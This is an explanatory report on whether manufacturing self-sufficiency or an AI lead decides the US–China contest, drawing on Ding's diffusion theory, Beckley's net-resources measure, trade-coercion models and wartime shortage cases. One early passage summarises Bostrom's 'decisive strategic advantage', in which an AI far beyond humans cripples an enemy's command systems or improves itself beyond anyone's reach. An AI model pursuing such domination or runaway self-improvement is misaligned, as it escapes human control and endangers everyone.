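# Manufacturing Self-Sufficiency and the AI Race Between the United States and China

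## What the question means and how AI depends on physical industry

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), but their strengths differ. American companies build the most capable AI models and have most of the world's compute, the processing power that trains and runs those models. Chinese companies refine most of the minerals that electronics require, make more consumer electronics than all other countries combined, and in 2024 installed more industrial robots than the rest of the world. Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that American laboratories were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and had roughly seven times the compute, while China had added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States.

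Whether manufacturing self-sufficiency decides the contest depends a good deal on what "self-sufficiency" and "winning" mean. People use both words for several different things.

### What counts as winning

A country has the frontier lead when its companies have the most capable AI models at a given moment. It has the adoption lead when AI is used more widely and productively across its economy than in its rival's. A strategic advantage is larger than either lead. It is an economic or military superiority that a rival cannot soon undo.

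A country can trail at the frontier and still lead in adoption. Many uses of AI, such as answering customers or inspecting parts on a production line, do not require the best model, and a cheap one that is some months behind will do. China's policy tends to favor adoption. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, describes a strategy of cheap, exportable, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A country can also lead at the frontier and be slow to adopt. The technology executive Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, notes that the American military can take more than a year to accredit a model for security. According to reports he cites, planners of the 2026 operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old.

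The usual argument that a frontier lead would become a strategic advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Wang's *2025 letter* explains Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" as a technological edge large enough for world domination. An AI far beyond human ability might cripple an enemy's command systems, or improve itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up. Sceptics ask what would happen before a rival caught up. The essayist Gwern, in *winning arms races*, imagines a country with a one-year lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, and asks whether it would hack the rival's laboratories, share the technology, or just enjoy a year of very fast growth until the rival's systems arrived. Graylin adds that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because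 Bostrom's argument depends on AI helping to design better AI, which atomic bombs could not do for later bombs.

Several writers conclude that there is no single race. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the United States would hold the "decisive advantage" if everything came down to compute and AGI. Chinese policymakers, though, care more about efficient models, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Graylin thinks Washington is running a simple race to a benchmark and an arms race, while China is increasingly running an innovation race with many winners and a platform race that never ends. Even Dean Ball, who helped write the American government's AI Action Plan, objects in *The Bitter Lessons* that the word "race" implies a shared idea of the destination. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI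 Arms Race' is Unhinged*, ask how real the race is.

Some analysts disagree. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, accepts that most countries can get by without their own frontier models, but argues that the contest between the United States and China is first-past-the-post. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls it "fundamentally a two-country race", but adds that it also tests each country's system of government and economy.

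Both sides of this argument have a stake in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how the heads of Palantir and Scale AI warned officials about China while their companies were winning defence contracts. Michael Froman, in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, finds the Chinese case against large language models self-serving too. China's preference for adoption is at least partly a response to a shortage of computing power. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the gap with American laboratories came mainly from a lack of compute. If that is right, more chips would lead China to compete in the race that it is said to be avoiding.

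### Capacity, self-sufficiency and chokepoints

"Being able to make things" can mean having productive capacity, being self-sufficient, or controlling a chokepoint. A city bakery that bakes 10,000 loaves a day has a large productive capacity, even if it buys all its flour from abroad. A farmhouse that grows its own wheat and bakes two loaves a week is self-sufficient but has hardly any capacity. If a single mill grinds the flour for every bakery in the region, the miller controls a chokepoint without baking any bread, because shutting the mill would stop all the bakeries.

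Countries mix these properties in the same way. Taiwan has an enormous capacity for making advanced chips but depends on foreign machines to do it. The Netherlands has a chokepoint in those machines but is nowhere near self-sufficient in AI. A small industry can also be a chokepoint. Germanium, a by-product of zinc, is produced in very small quantities, but it goes into the core of the optical fibre that connects computers in a data centre. Rhodium Group reports that China controls about 79% of production, so restricting the supply could delay data centres that are among the most expensive buildings in the world.

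A chokepoint's power depends on how long its targets need to find another supplier and on what they can withhold in return. Späth points out that American influence over sales of chipmaking machines depends on a partner, the Netherlands, while China needs no partner for its hold on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. Washington can influence the Dutch sales because the machines contain American parts and because the Netherlands relies on the United States for its security.

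### From ore to application

The AI supply chain starts with **refined minerals**, the pure metals and compounds that refineries produce from ore. Rare earths go into the magnets of electric motors, which drive robots and parts of chipmaking machines. Graphite goes into batteries, and gallium into specialised chips. Many countries have mines, but much of the ore goes to China for processing. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, by Rhodium Group's count.

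**Electricity** comes from coal, gas, nuclear fuel, water, wind and sunlight, and reaches users through transformers and high-voltage lines. China is known for building power plants and grids quickly. American developers have the money for data centres but wait for permits, grid connections and equipment.

Chips are made on thin discs of silicon called wafers. **Lithography machines** use light to print the circuits onto each wafer, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy these machines, so they expose each wafer several times on older ones. Chan explains that this ruins more chips and makes the good ones more expensive.

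**Chip fabrication** is a separate business from chip design. Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate AI, designs its chips but has no factory to make them. It sends the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the great majority of the world's most advanced chips from silicon wafers and very pure chemicals. Samsung in South Korea makes most of the rest. In China, Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC makes them, on a much smaller scale.

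An AI processor is of little use without **high-bandwidth memory (HBM)**, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply it with data quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. The Chinese firm ChangXin Memory Technologies is trying to make it too. Rhodium Group expects memory to limit China's output of finished AI chips even if SMIC succeeds in making the processors.

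**Data centres** combine chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, with cooling equipment, optical fibre and a large supply of power. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are the biggest builders, and Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei are among the main Chinese ones. Researchers use the data centres' compute, along with data, to train **models**. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American developers, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are prominent in China. Running a finished model for its users also takes compute, and the amount needed grows as people use AI more. A shortage of chips therefore hurts adoption as well as research.

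The last step is **devices and applications**. Phones, drones, cars and robots put AI to use in the physical world, and manufacturers build them from motors, batteries, sensors and older, cheaper kinds of chip. A humanoid robot may contain about a thousand of these chips. China dominates the making of devices, and the drone maker DJI, of Shenzhen, is the usual example of its success. American companies lead in applications, from ChatGPT to business software.

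The supply chain is circular, since the machines that make chips contain magnets that depend on the refineries at the start of the chain. No country has the whole chain. American strength in chips depends on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands and Japan. Rhodium Group judges that China is the only country with a credible path to doing most of it alone, but China would still have to improve at its weakest steps, advanced chips and memory.

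### The rival theses

The manufacturing thesis holds that whoever makes the physical goods wins in the end. Its supporters argue that ideas in AI spread quickly because laboratories publish methods, researchers change employers, developers release open-weight models, and a rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one. Factories are slower to copy because dense supplier networks and workers' practical knowledge take decades to build. In this view, the American lead rests mainly on scarce advanced chips, and a country already good at making nearly everything else will probably learn to make chips too. It would then have the electricity to run them and the factories to turn AI's designs into goods. Wang's *2025 letter* warns that Americans may use AI to produce more presentations and lawsuits while China uses it to produce more electronics, drones and munitions. In the meantime,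 China can withhold minerals and parts that its rivals cannot yet replace.

In the November 2026 essay, Wang writes of once thinking China was better placed in the long run, but becoming less sure over the past year. The gap in compute is still widening, competitive Chinese chips look at least a decade away, and the Chinese economy is weak. This doesn't refute the thesis that the manufacturer wins in the end, but it suggests the win would come later.

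The AI-first thesis reverses the order and holds that the country with the best AI can rebuild or buy the rest. In its strongest form, the thesis is about speed. Once AI can do the work of researchers and engineers, the leading country can use millions of copies to improve AI, and then to design chips, refineries, robots and the factories that make them. Skills that took China thirty years to acquire might take a few years or less. The leader would also be rich enough to buy what it did not yet make from other countries. A version of this view is common in San Francisco, where someone at a party told Wang not to worry about manufacturing "because AI will solve it for us." The thesis also provides a rationale for American restrictions on chip sales, even though they push China to develop substitutes, because substitutes that take a decade would arrive too late if the contest ends within years.

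Some evidence supports the premise that frontier models confer powers that a follower lacks. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. The head of the Chinese security company 360 said that this left China under "one-way transparency", since the Americans could see weaknesses that Chinese engineers could not yet find and repair. However, Rhodium Group expected China to have a similar model within months, which is too little time to build a refinery. The AI-first thesis therefore holds only if the lead grows or industry changes much faster than it ever has. The leader's own supplies must also last until then, and money would not help if a supplier refused to sell.

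A middle position is that production matters but one country need not do it all. Rhodium Group argues that the United States cannot match China's scale and that "only a coalition can". Its proposed coalition includes the G7, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, Mexico, Norway and Israel. Most of the steps in chipmaking already take place within this group. By pooling demand, it could give new refineries and component makers enough customers to survive against cheaper Chinese competitors. Späth uses the term "managed dependency" for a similar idea about smaller states, which cannot avoid relying on foreign suppliers but can choose them, spread the risk and bargain over terms.

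The plan's weak point is trust, because it asks members to accept higher prices, common tariffs on China and lasting reliance on one another. In June 2026 an American export-control order led Anthropic to cut off its Fable 5 model for all users within days of its launch. Rhodium Group describes a backlash among middle powers that now wonder whether they can safely rely on access to American AI. New mines are also slow to open. The International Energy Agency puts the average lead time for rare-earth projects outside China at about eight years, so even a united coalition would stay exposed into the 2030s.

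These positions disagree mainly about timing, which some kinds of evidence measure better than others. Past embargoes and the restrictions that Washington and Beijing have placed on each other's supplies show how long a country takes to replace a lost supplier. Counts of chips, gigawatts and refineries show where the two countries stand today, but not who will be ahead in ten years. Earlier industrial revolutions show whether inventors or producers gained more power over the long run, though their machines could not design their own successors, as AI might. Studies of factories can test whether AI raises output where companies install it, and wars show how much production matters when both sides are using up equipment quickly. The record of subsidies and investment helps show whether governments can deliberately build industries they lack. The evidence on the AI-first thesis's central claim,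 that AI could automate research and then production, comes mainly from economic models, whose results depend heavily on how easily machines and software can substitute for whatever remains scarce.

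## Theories of how technology and production make states powerful

Most scholars of international relations agree that new technology has helped some states overtake others since the late 18th century. They disagree about whether those states succeeded by dominating the newest industries or by using new technology across the whole economy. Scholars also debate how to measure a state's power.

### Leading sectors

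The historian Paul Kennedy, in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), described countries that first gained economic leadership and then turned it into military and political influence. Leading-sector theory tries to explain how countries gain that leadership. A leading sector is a new industry that grows much faster than the rest of the economy, as cotton textiles did in Britain. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the theory, which is that great powers rose through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

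The mechanism is the profit from being first to commercialise a breakthrough. The leading country has few competitors for some years, so its firms can charge high prices and sell worldwide. They spend the profits on research and bigger plants, which lower their costs and make it harder for foreign firms to enter the industry. The country's lead grows while the industry is young, then shrinks as the technique spreads abroad. A government that believes this theory will train a small number of brilliant scientists, pay for research and try to stop inventions from leaving the country.

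People who apply the theory today will expect the United States to come out ahead if they think the leading sector is chip design, or China if they think it is batteries and solar panels.

### Ding's theory of general-purpose technologies

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, proposed a rival theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) reports that Microsoft and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak took notice of the book. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, matter most. They keep improving for decades, and they need further inventions to go with them. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding notes that nearly every sector of the economy could use them.

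At first, a general-purpose technology does little for productivity, because each industry has to work out how to use it. Ding describes the electrification of American factories in ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Factory owners first used electric motors to drive groups of machines. The large gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. The dynamo took about four decades to have a clear effect on the American economy.

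The gains are also broad. If an industry that makes up 3% of the economy doubles its productivity, national output rises by about 3%. A general-purpose technology that raises productivity by only 10% in industries that make up 80% of the economy raises output by 8%. A country can therefore gain more by using a technology widely than by dominating the industry that makes it.

Ding argues that how fast a technology spreads depends mainly on ordinary engineers, because thousands of firms need someone who can install, adapt and fix the new equipment. He calls the schools, courses and technical associations that train these engineers "skill infrastructure". In his account, the country with the widest base of such engineers adopts the technology faster, its productivity pulls ahead over several decades, and its larger economy eventually supports greater military power.

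### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tests the two theories on three cases. In the first industrial revolution, roughly 1780 to 1840, Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands. According to leading-sector theory, the main cause was the cotton industry, whose inventors gave British mills a head start. That theory implies that British growth should have jumped soon after the inventions, but the Foundation for American Innovation points out that productivity and industrial output began their steep rise only decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame. Ding attributes Britain's lead to iron machinery, which spread gradually through many trades. Britain had more competent mechanics than its rivals, and some of them learned at evening lectures and mechanics' institutes. Other historians point to Britain's cheap coal, but Ding replies that the Netherlands also had cheap access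 to coal by the time iron machinery took off.

The United States passed Britain in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) and Germany never did, although on the leading-sector view Germany led the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914. German firms dominated synthetic dyes, the most scientific industry of the day, and the best American chemists went to Germany for their doctorates. Ding attributes the American gains to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from one industry to the next. Even in chemistry, the Americans gained by spreading what others had discovered. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other schools turned basic chemical processes into a standard discipline, chemical engineering, and its graduates applied it to petroleum and food preservation as well as dyes.

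The choice of productivity as the yardstick matters because a country can be very powerful without leading in productivity, though the two are related. Germany's steel output passed Britain's before 1914, and Germany was strong enough to fight Britain, France and Russia at once. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding 2021), the doctoral thesis behind the book, even describes the period as one in which America and Germany overtook Britain.

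Japan is the hardest case for leading-sector theory. In the 1980s, American policymakers feared that Japan would become the leading economic power through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990. In the 1990s, however, Japan stopped catching up in productivity and income per person, while American firms pulled further ahead in their use of computers. Although Japan was better at making much of the hardware, it benefited less from it. The United States had far more software engineers and computer scientists to put computers to use, including in services, where Japan was weak.

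David Kang offers a simpler explanation in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of the book. He argues that Japan had too few people to match the American economy. Kang puts Japan's population in the 1990s at about a third of America's. Ding's figure of about half is correct, but even then Japan would have needed about twice the American income per person to match America's total output. Kang also blames politics, since Japanese governments put off reforms and the economy grew by only about 1% a year from 1990 to 2019. Population cannot explain Ding's first case, because Britain had far fewer people than France, but it fits the other two about as well as Ding's theory does.

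### Evidence from more countries, and from China

Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, so Ding added a statistical test with a wider group of countries. It examines whether countries with better software-engineering education also use computers more widely. Drezner, reviewing the book, thinks the statistical evidence strengthens its argument. But the test covers only the link from skills to adoption, not whether wider adoption made any of these countries powerful. Wealth could also explain a correlation between skills and adoption, since rich countries tend to have both more programmers and more computers.

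In a 2023 paper, *The Diffusion Deficit*, Ding applied the theory to China. According to the abstract in Ding's list of publications, *Research*, assessments of China as a scientific superpower rely too much on its ability to invent and too little on its ability to spread inventions. Ding compares the United States before 1914 with the Soviet Union after the Second World War to show that focusing on invention can be misleading. China ranks lower on spreading technology than on inventing it. Schneider, who interviewed Ding about the paper for the podcast *ChinaTalk*, says the result is that China does much worse at diffusion than mainstream accounts imply.

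Ding points to 159 American universities that meet a low minimum standard for training AI engineers, compared with 29 in China. American companies and universities also write more AI papers together than Chinese ones do. Counting universities is a rough measure, since one large Chinese university might train as many engineers as several small American ones. China's lead in installing industrial robots is also hard to reconcile with a general failure to adopt technology. Chinese factories may adopt technology quickly while offices and small firms do not. Ding's evidence of China's weaknesses fits this explanation, since it is mostly about software and business computing.

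Ding also warns that adoption statistics can overstate how much AI is being used. A Chinese hospital that announces it has "integrated" DeepSeek may only want publicity, and an American firm where one employee experiments with ChatGPT has not meaningfully adopted AI. Ding cites a 2015 study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, which found that new technology now reaches the leading firms of different countries faster than it used to, while the gap between those firms and others in their own countries has widened. If this holds for AI, a Chinese laboratory could copy an American model within months, but most Chinese businesses could still take many years to use it well.

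### Net and gross resources

Both theories need a way to compare states' power, which is usually measured by gross totals such as GDP, population or military spending. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that these totals mislead because they don't subtract what a country must spend on its own people. Suppose two countries each produce $1 trillion a year, but one has 10 million people and the other has 500 million. The smaller country has $100,000 per person and can easily pay for a navy, while the larger has $2,000 per person and needs almost all of it for food, housing and police. A country's net resources are what remains after such costs.

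No government publishes a figure for net resources, so Beckley approximates them by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. GDP represents size, and GDP per person represents efficiency. The measure equals GDP squared divided by population, so a country's score halves if its population doubles and its output stays the same.

Beckley tested the measure on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years, and it predicted the winners more accurately than gross measures did. In the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, for example, China had a much larger economy than Britain and lost badly. But rich countries usually also have better weapons and better-organised governments, so Beckley's result does not prove that net resources won these wars.

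Ding puts China's GDP at about 65% of America's. China has about four times as many people, so its GDP per person is about 16% of America's. Multiplying the two gives China about 11% of America's score on Beckley's measure. That makes the United States roughly nine times as powerful, which seems too much. The 65% is based on market exchange rates. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its GDP is about 1.3 times America's, and its score rises to about 42% of America's.

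| Country and price basis | GDP (US = 1) | Population (US = 1) | GDP per person (US = 1) | Beckley's measure (US = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, mid-2020s, market exchange rates | 0.65 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| China, mid-2020s, adjusted for prices | 1.3 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Japan, mid-1990s, market exchange rates | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| Japan, mid-1990s, adjusted for prices | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.36 |

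The rows for Japan use two figures from Ding's reply to Kang: Japan's GDP reached 71% of America's, and its GDP per person reached 85%. Japan had half America's population, so the two figures can't use the same price basis, and the 85% is presumably adjusted for prices. At market rates, Japan equals the United States on Beckley's measure in the mid-1990s, though it was not a superpower then. Market rates make sense for a country that buys its weapons and machines abroad, but China makes most of its own and pays its workers in its own currency, so the adjusted figure is probably closer to the truth for China.

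China would also have to grow more to catch up on Beckley's measure than on total GDP. Kang notes that China can match America's total GDP with a quarter of America's GDP per person. To match the American score on Beckley's measure, China would need half of America's GDP per person, which would make its total GDP twice America's.

Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, doubts that any single number can measure national power. When Nigeria revised its statistics in 2014, its recorded GDP rose by 89%, but no serious scholar concluded that the country had become almost twice as powerful. Beckley's measure squares GDP, so Nigeria's score would have risen to about 3.6 times its old level. Kitchen also objects more broadly that different kinds of resources do not convert into one another and that their value depends on the dispute. The United States had far more resources than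 North Vietnam but still failed to get what it wanted. In a dispute over AI supplies, the Netherlands' chipmaking machines would give it far more power than its GDP suggests.

### How well the theories hold up

Ding's comparison depends on how one classifies industries. For the first industrial revolution, his thesis lists cotton, iron and steam power as candidate leading sectors, and iron, the steam engine and the factory system as candidate general-purpose technologies. Iron and steam are on both lists, so their success could support either theory. Earlier scholars also disagreed about which sectors were leading, as a table in the thesis shows. Ding therefore tests the theories by asking whether growth came early in a few industries or late in many. This is a fair test, but with only three cases, a different reading of one would change the overall result.

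Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight. A government cannot act on the theory if nobody can tell beforehand which technologies will become general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers have made progress on identifying them. Sergio Petralia, for example, searches patents for words related to a technology and counts how many technical fields those patents come from. Drezner also doubts that any politician would invest in benefits that are decades away. Ding points to the training programmes in the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and adds that leaders can at least learn from the theory what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would have become engineers in America.

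Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask which institutions make a country good at spreading technology. They complain that the book tends to infer which institutions are good from the fact that technology spread. Ding accepts that the institutions have changed form, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but maintains that their function has stayed the same. His answer leaves the argument partly circular. A forecaster in 1980 would have struggled to know that American computer science departments would matter more than Japanese skill in electronics.

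Wei and Solingen also raise the possibility that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can reproduce itself and replace workers quickly. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, and how quickly they did so depended on their number and skill. If the AI-first thesis is right, AI could work out its own uses in each industry, which would remove the shortage of engineers at the centre of Ding's theory. A country's compute would then matter more than its number of universities, and an early lead might compound much as leading-sector theory predicts, but through research results instead of profits.

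In the ECIPE interview, Ding answers that people also expected computers to spread quickly, but they took decades to show up in productivity figures. The delay has shrunk a little from one technology to the next. Ding dates modern AI from 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest, and did not expect a huge effect on productivity in any country before 2030. He sees established interests and the slow work of reorganising firms as obstacles. Better AI would not automatically remove either one. A hospital would still have to persuade its doctors to work differently, and a factory would still have to wait for new machines. But past delays are weak evidence about tasks, possibly including AI research, that AI can do entirely on computers without waiting for an organisation to change.

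### What the theories imply about factories

In leading-sector theory, factories matter if they belong to the new industry and sell their products abroad. This is in some ways the opposite of self-sufficiency. Britain's cotton mills, for example, ran on imported raw cotton and exported much of their cloth. A modern equivalent would be a country that dominates AI chips or robots, imports its minerals and parts, and earns high profits on its exports.

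In Ding's theory, factories matter mainly as users of technology. A country could import every chip and still become more productive than its rivals if its businesses used chips better. Ding argues that Europe, for example, can compete on productivity without technology giants of its own. Military power is a partial exception. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how electricity changed warfare and concluded that general-purpose technologies favour armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base in those technologies. China's factories might therefore matter more in a war than in a contest over productivity.

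On Beckley's measure, a factory adds to a state's power only by raising GDP. A government that pays heavily to make goods at home that it could buy more cheaply abroad would normally lower its net resources, at least while trade continues. This changes if a foreign supplier cuts off sales, but GDP figures don't account for that risk.

None of the three theories includes self-sufficiency as a cause of success, and none deals much with what happens when a supplier refuses to sell. Wei and Solingen ask whether dependence on foreign platforms and standards could block a country from spreading a technology at home, but Ding's reply to the reviewers does not address this. An earlier paper by Ding and Dafoe, *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), comes closer. In that paper, a good can be strategic because early leads in it build on themselves, because many industries benefit from it, or because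 a country depends on outsiders for it. Advanced chips are strategic for all three reasons. Many refined minerals are strategic mainly because of dependence, so a country could neglect them for decades without losing much, as long as its suppliers kept selling.

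## What it costs a country to lose a foreign supplier: theory and past cases

Adam Smith, the best-known advocate of free trade, made an exception for defence. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he supported Britain's Navigation Acts, which kept many foreign ships out of British trade and made goods more expensive. He did so because the Acts gave Britain more ships and sailors, and he ranked defence above wealth. He also thought a country might reasonably tax its other industries to support one it needed for war, such as sailcloth or gunpowder.

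The exception is hard to apply because the owners of almost any industry can claim that the country needs it for defence. Judging this claim requires some idea of how much power a foreign supplier gains from trade and how much its customers would lose if it stopped selling.

### How trade gives a supplier power

The economist Albert Hirschman, who had fled Nazi Germany, examined how Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), as Conversable Economist's *Geoeconomics and Rethinking the Logic of Trade* (2026) recounts. Both sides gained from the trade, but not equally. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Ending the trade would have been disastrous for Bulgaria but only inconvenient for Germany, so Germany could demand favours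 without ever stopping it.

Hirschman later saw a weakness in this argument. He pointed out in his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry* that the weaker country usually pays far more attention to the relationship. It may therefore work harder to escape than the stronger country works to keep it dependent.

Trade shares also don't measure the power a state gains by controlling the centre of a network. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers join the system that most others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Iran did very little trade with the United States, so trade shares would have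 understated American power over it.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) puts these ideas into a formal model. A dominant country, or hegemon, threatens to withhold goods or services unless foreign firms or governments do what it wants. They give in if obeying costs them less than losing the supplies. The hegemon's power is therefore the difference between what its customers earn with its supplies and what they would earn with the best available substitutes.

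In the model, economies of scale increase both the gains from trade and the hegemon's power. As customers move to the largest supplier, its costs fall, while its competitors stay small and expensive. Clayton and colleagues note that China might therefore gain power by subsidising its exports. Low prices discourage other countries from building factories, so they have nowhere else to buy if China later stops selling. But a hegemon that threatens its customers too often will drive them to build alternatives, so it can sometimes keep more power by promising restraint.

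Using data from 2019, Clayton and colleagues estimate that almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing, while much of America's comes from finance. The calculation lumps most goods together, so it can miss a chokepoint in one mineral. It also assumes customers have time to rearrange their purchases, so it is a poor guide to the first months of a cut-off.

### A formula for the loss

How much a country loses depends on its elasticity of substitution, the number that describes how easily producers can replace one input with others. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, use a standard formula called the constant-elasticity production function:

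Y = [α^(1/σ) · G^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, G is the input at risk, and X is everything else, such as labour and machines. The share of costs that goes on G in normal times is α, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If G falls to a fraction g of its old level and X stays the same, output as a fraction of its old level is:

[(1−α) + α · g^(−(1−σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

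If an input accounts for 1% of costs and its supply falls by half, α is 0.01 and g is 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, the bracket is 0.99 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01. The outer exponent is −1, so output falls to 1/1.01 of its old level, a loss of about 1%. With an elasticity of 0.1, the bracket is 0.99 + 0.01 × 512 = 6.11. The outer exponent is −1/9, so output falls to 0.82 of its old level, a loss of about 18%.

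If the elasticity of substitution is zero, producers must use their inputs in fixed proportions, so halving the supply of one input halves output. A carmaker that needs one control chip per car can build only half as many cars with half the chips, however cheap the chips were. The workers and machines that would have built the other cars stand idle.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if supply falls by 20% | by 50% | by 90% |
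|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 18% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 36% | 87% |
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 90% |

Moll and colleagues emphasise the difference between an elasticity of substitution of zero and one of 0.05. When the supply of an input falls by 20%, this slight flexibility reduces the loss of output from 20% to 2.7%. But the advantage shrinks as the cut deepens, and at any elasticity below one, output falls to zero if the input disappears completely. Losing the last tenth of the supply can therefore reduce a country's output far more than losing the first tenth.

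The formula simplifies by treating elasticities as constant. In practice, firms give up the least important uses of an input first, so each further saving is harder. However, an economy is more flexible than any single factory. A glassworks may be unable to run without gas, but its customers can import glass.

### Why time matters

Elasticities rise with time. Moll and colleagues give the example of a glass furnace, which engineers can't switch from gas to oil overnight but can convert given enough time. Over several years, firms can redesign products, open mines and train workers. The *Appendix to “What if?”* (2022), written for a forecast of what Germany would lose without Russian energy, cites an average short-run elasticity of 0.18 for natural gas. In the worked example, that would mean a loss of about 4%. However, such estimates come mostly from ordinary price changes and may not hold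 when half the supply disappears.

A stockpile lets a country keep producing while it adjusts. Suppose one country imports 90% of a mineral and has stored two years' supply, while another imports only 30% and has stored none. Both lose their imports, and both need 18 months to build a refinery. Together with domestic output, the first country's stockpile would last about 27 months, so it would never run short. The second country would have 30% less than it needs for 18 months. The size of a country's stockpile and the time it needs to replace the supplier can matter more than the share of the mineral it imports.

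### Food in three wars

In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), the economist Mancur Olson asked why Britain, which depended heavily on trade, avoided famine in the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars. During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was able to buy some grain from its enemy. Napoleon licensed the sales in 1810, after a poor British harvest, partly to drain Britain of gold.

The First World War is the best test, because Germany and Britain tried to starve each other. Before the war, Germany protected its farmers with tariffs and produced 80% of its food, while Britain produced 35%. Yet the British ate adequately and the Germans went hungry (Broadberry and Vonyó 2025, *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*). By summer 1917, the official German ration had dropped to about 1,100 calories a day. British consumption never fell below 3,300 calories a day per adult man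 or equivalent.

Britain made many small substitutions. Farmers ploughed up pasture to grow grain and potatoes, which yield more calories per acre than livestock. The government restricted brewing. Builders put up fewer houses and factories, which freed ships that would have carried timber and iron. Merchants bought more from North America and less from more distant countries, so each ship could make more voyages.

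A country that grows most of its own food can still go hungry if it diverts labour and supplies from its farms. Germany's farms lost men, horses and fertiliser to the war effort. Broadberry and Vonyó attribute only about a quarter of the fall in German food consumption to lost imports, and the rest to falling production at home.

At the start of the Second World War, Britain again imported nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first months of the war, but calories per person hardly changed. In a commentary for VoxEU, the economic historian Mark Harrison explains Olson's reasoning that no good is essential in all its uses and that rich countries have many uses they can give up. German factories also adapted after American bombers destroyed most of the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt in 1943. The plants had about half of Germany's ball-bearing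 capacity, but war production hardly suffered because manufacturers found that plain bearings would do for many machines.

Britain's imports never stopped, so its survival doesn't show that a country can do without them. Its navy kept the sea lanes open, and more than 99% of the ships that sailed in convoys in 1917 and 1918 arrived safely. American shipyards replaced much of the lost tonnage. A country with the same farms but without a strong navy or rich allies might have starved.

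### Rubber, nitrates and fuel

The United States lost about 90% of its natural rubber supply when Japan conquered South-East Asia in early 1942. That September, a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch found that the country had about 580,000 tons in stock and expected to import another 50,000 by the end of 1943. The armed forces and other essential users would need about 840,000 tons in that time, even if nobody made tyres for private cars. Synthetic rubber had to fill the gap of about 210,000 tons.

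The government rationed petrol across the country, mainly to save tyres, and paid for dozens of new plants. Synthetic rubber output rose from about 22,000 tons in 1942 to about 230,000 in 1943 and more than 700,000 in 1944. The stockpile lasted just long enough for production to grow. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, since German companies had developed a similar kind before the war and American firms had some of the patents. The Americans mostly had to build and improve plants, which is quicker than inventing a process.

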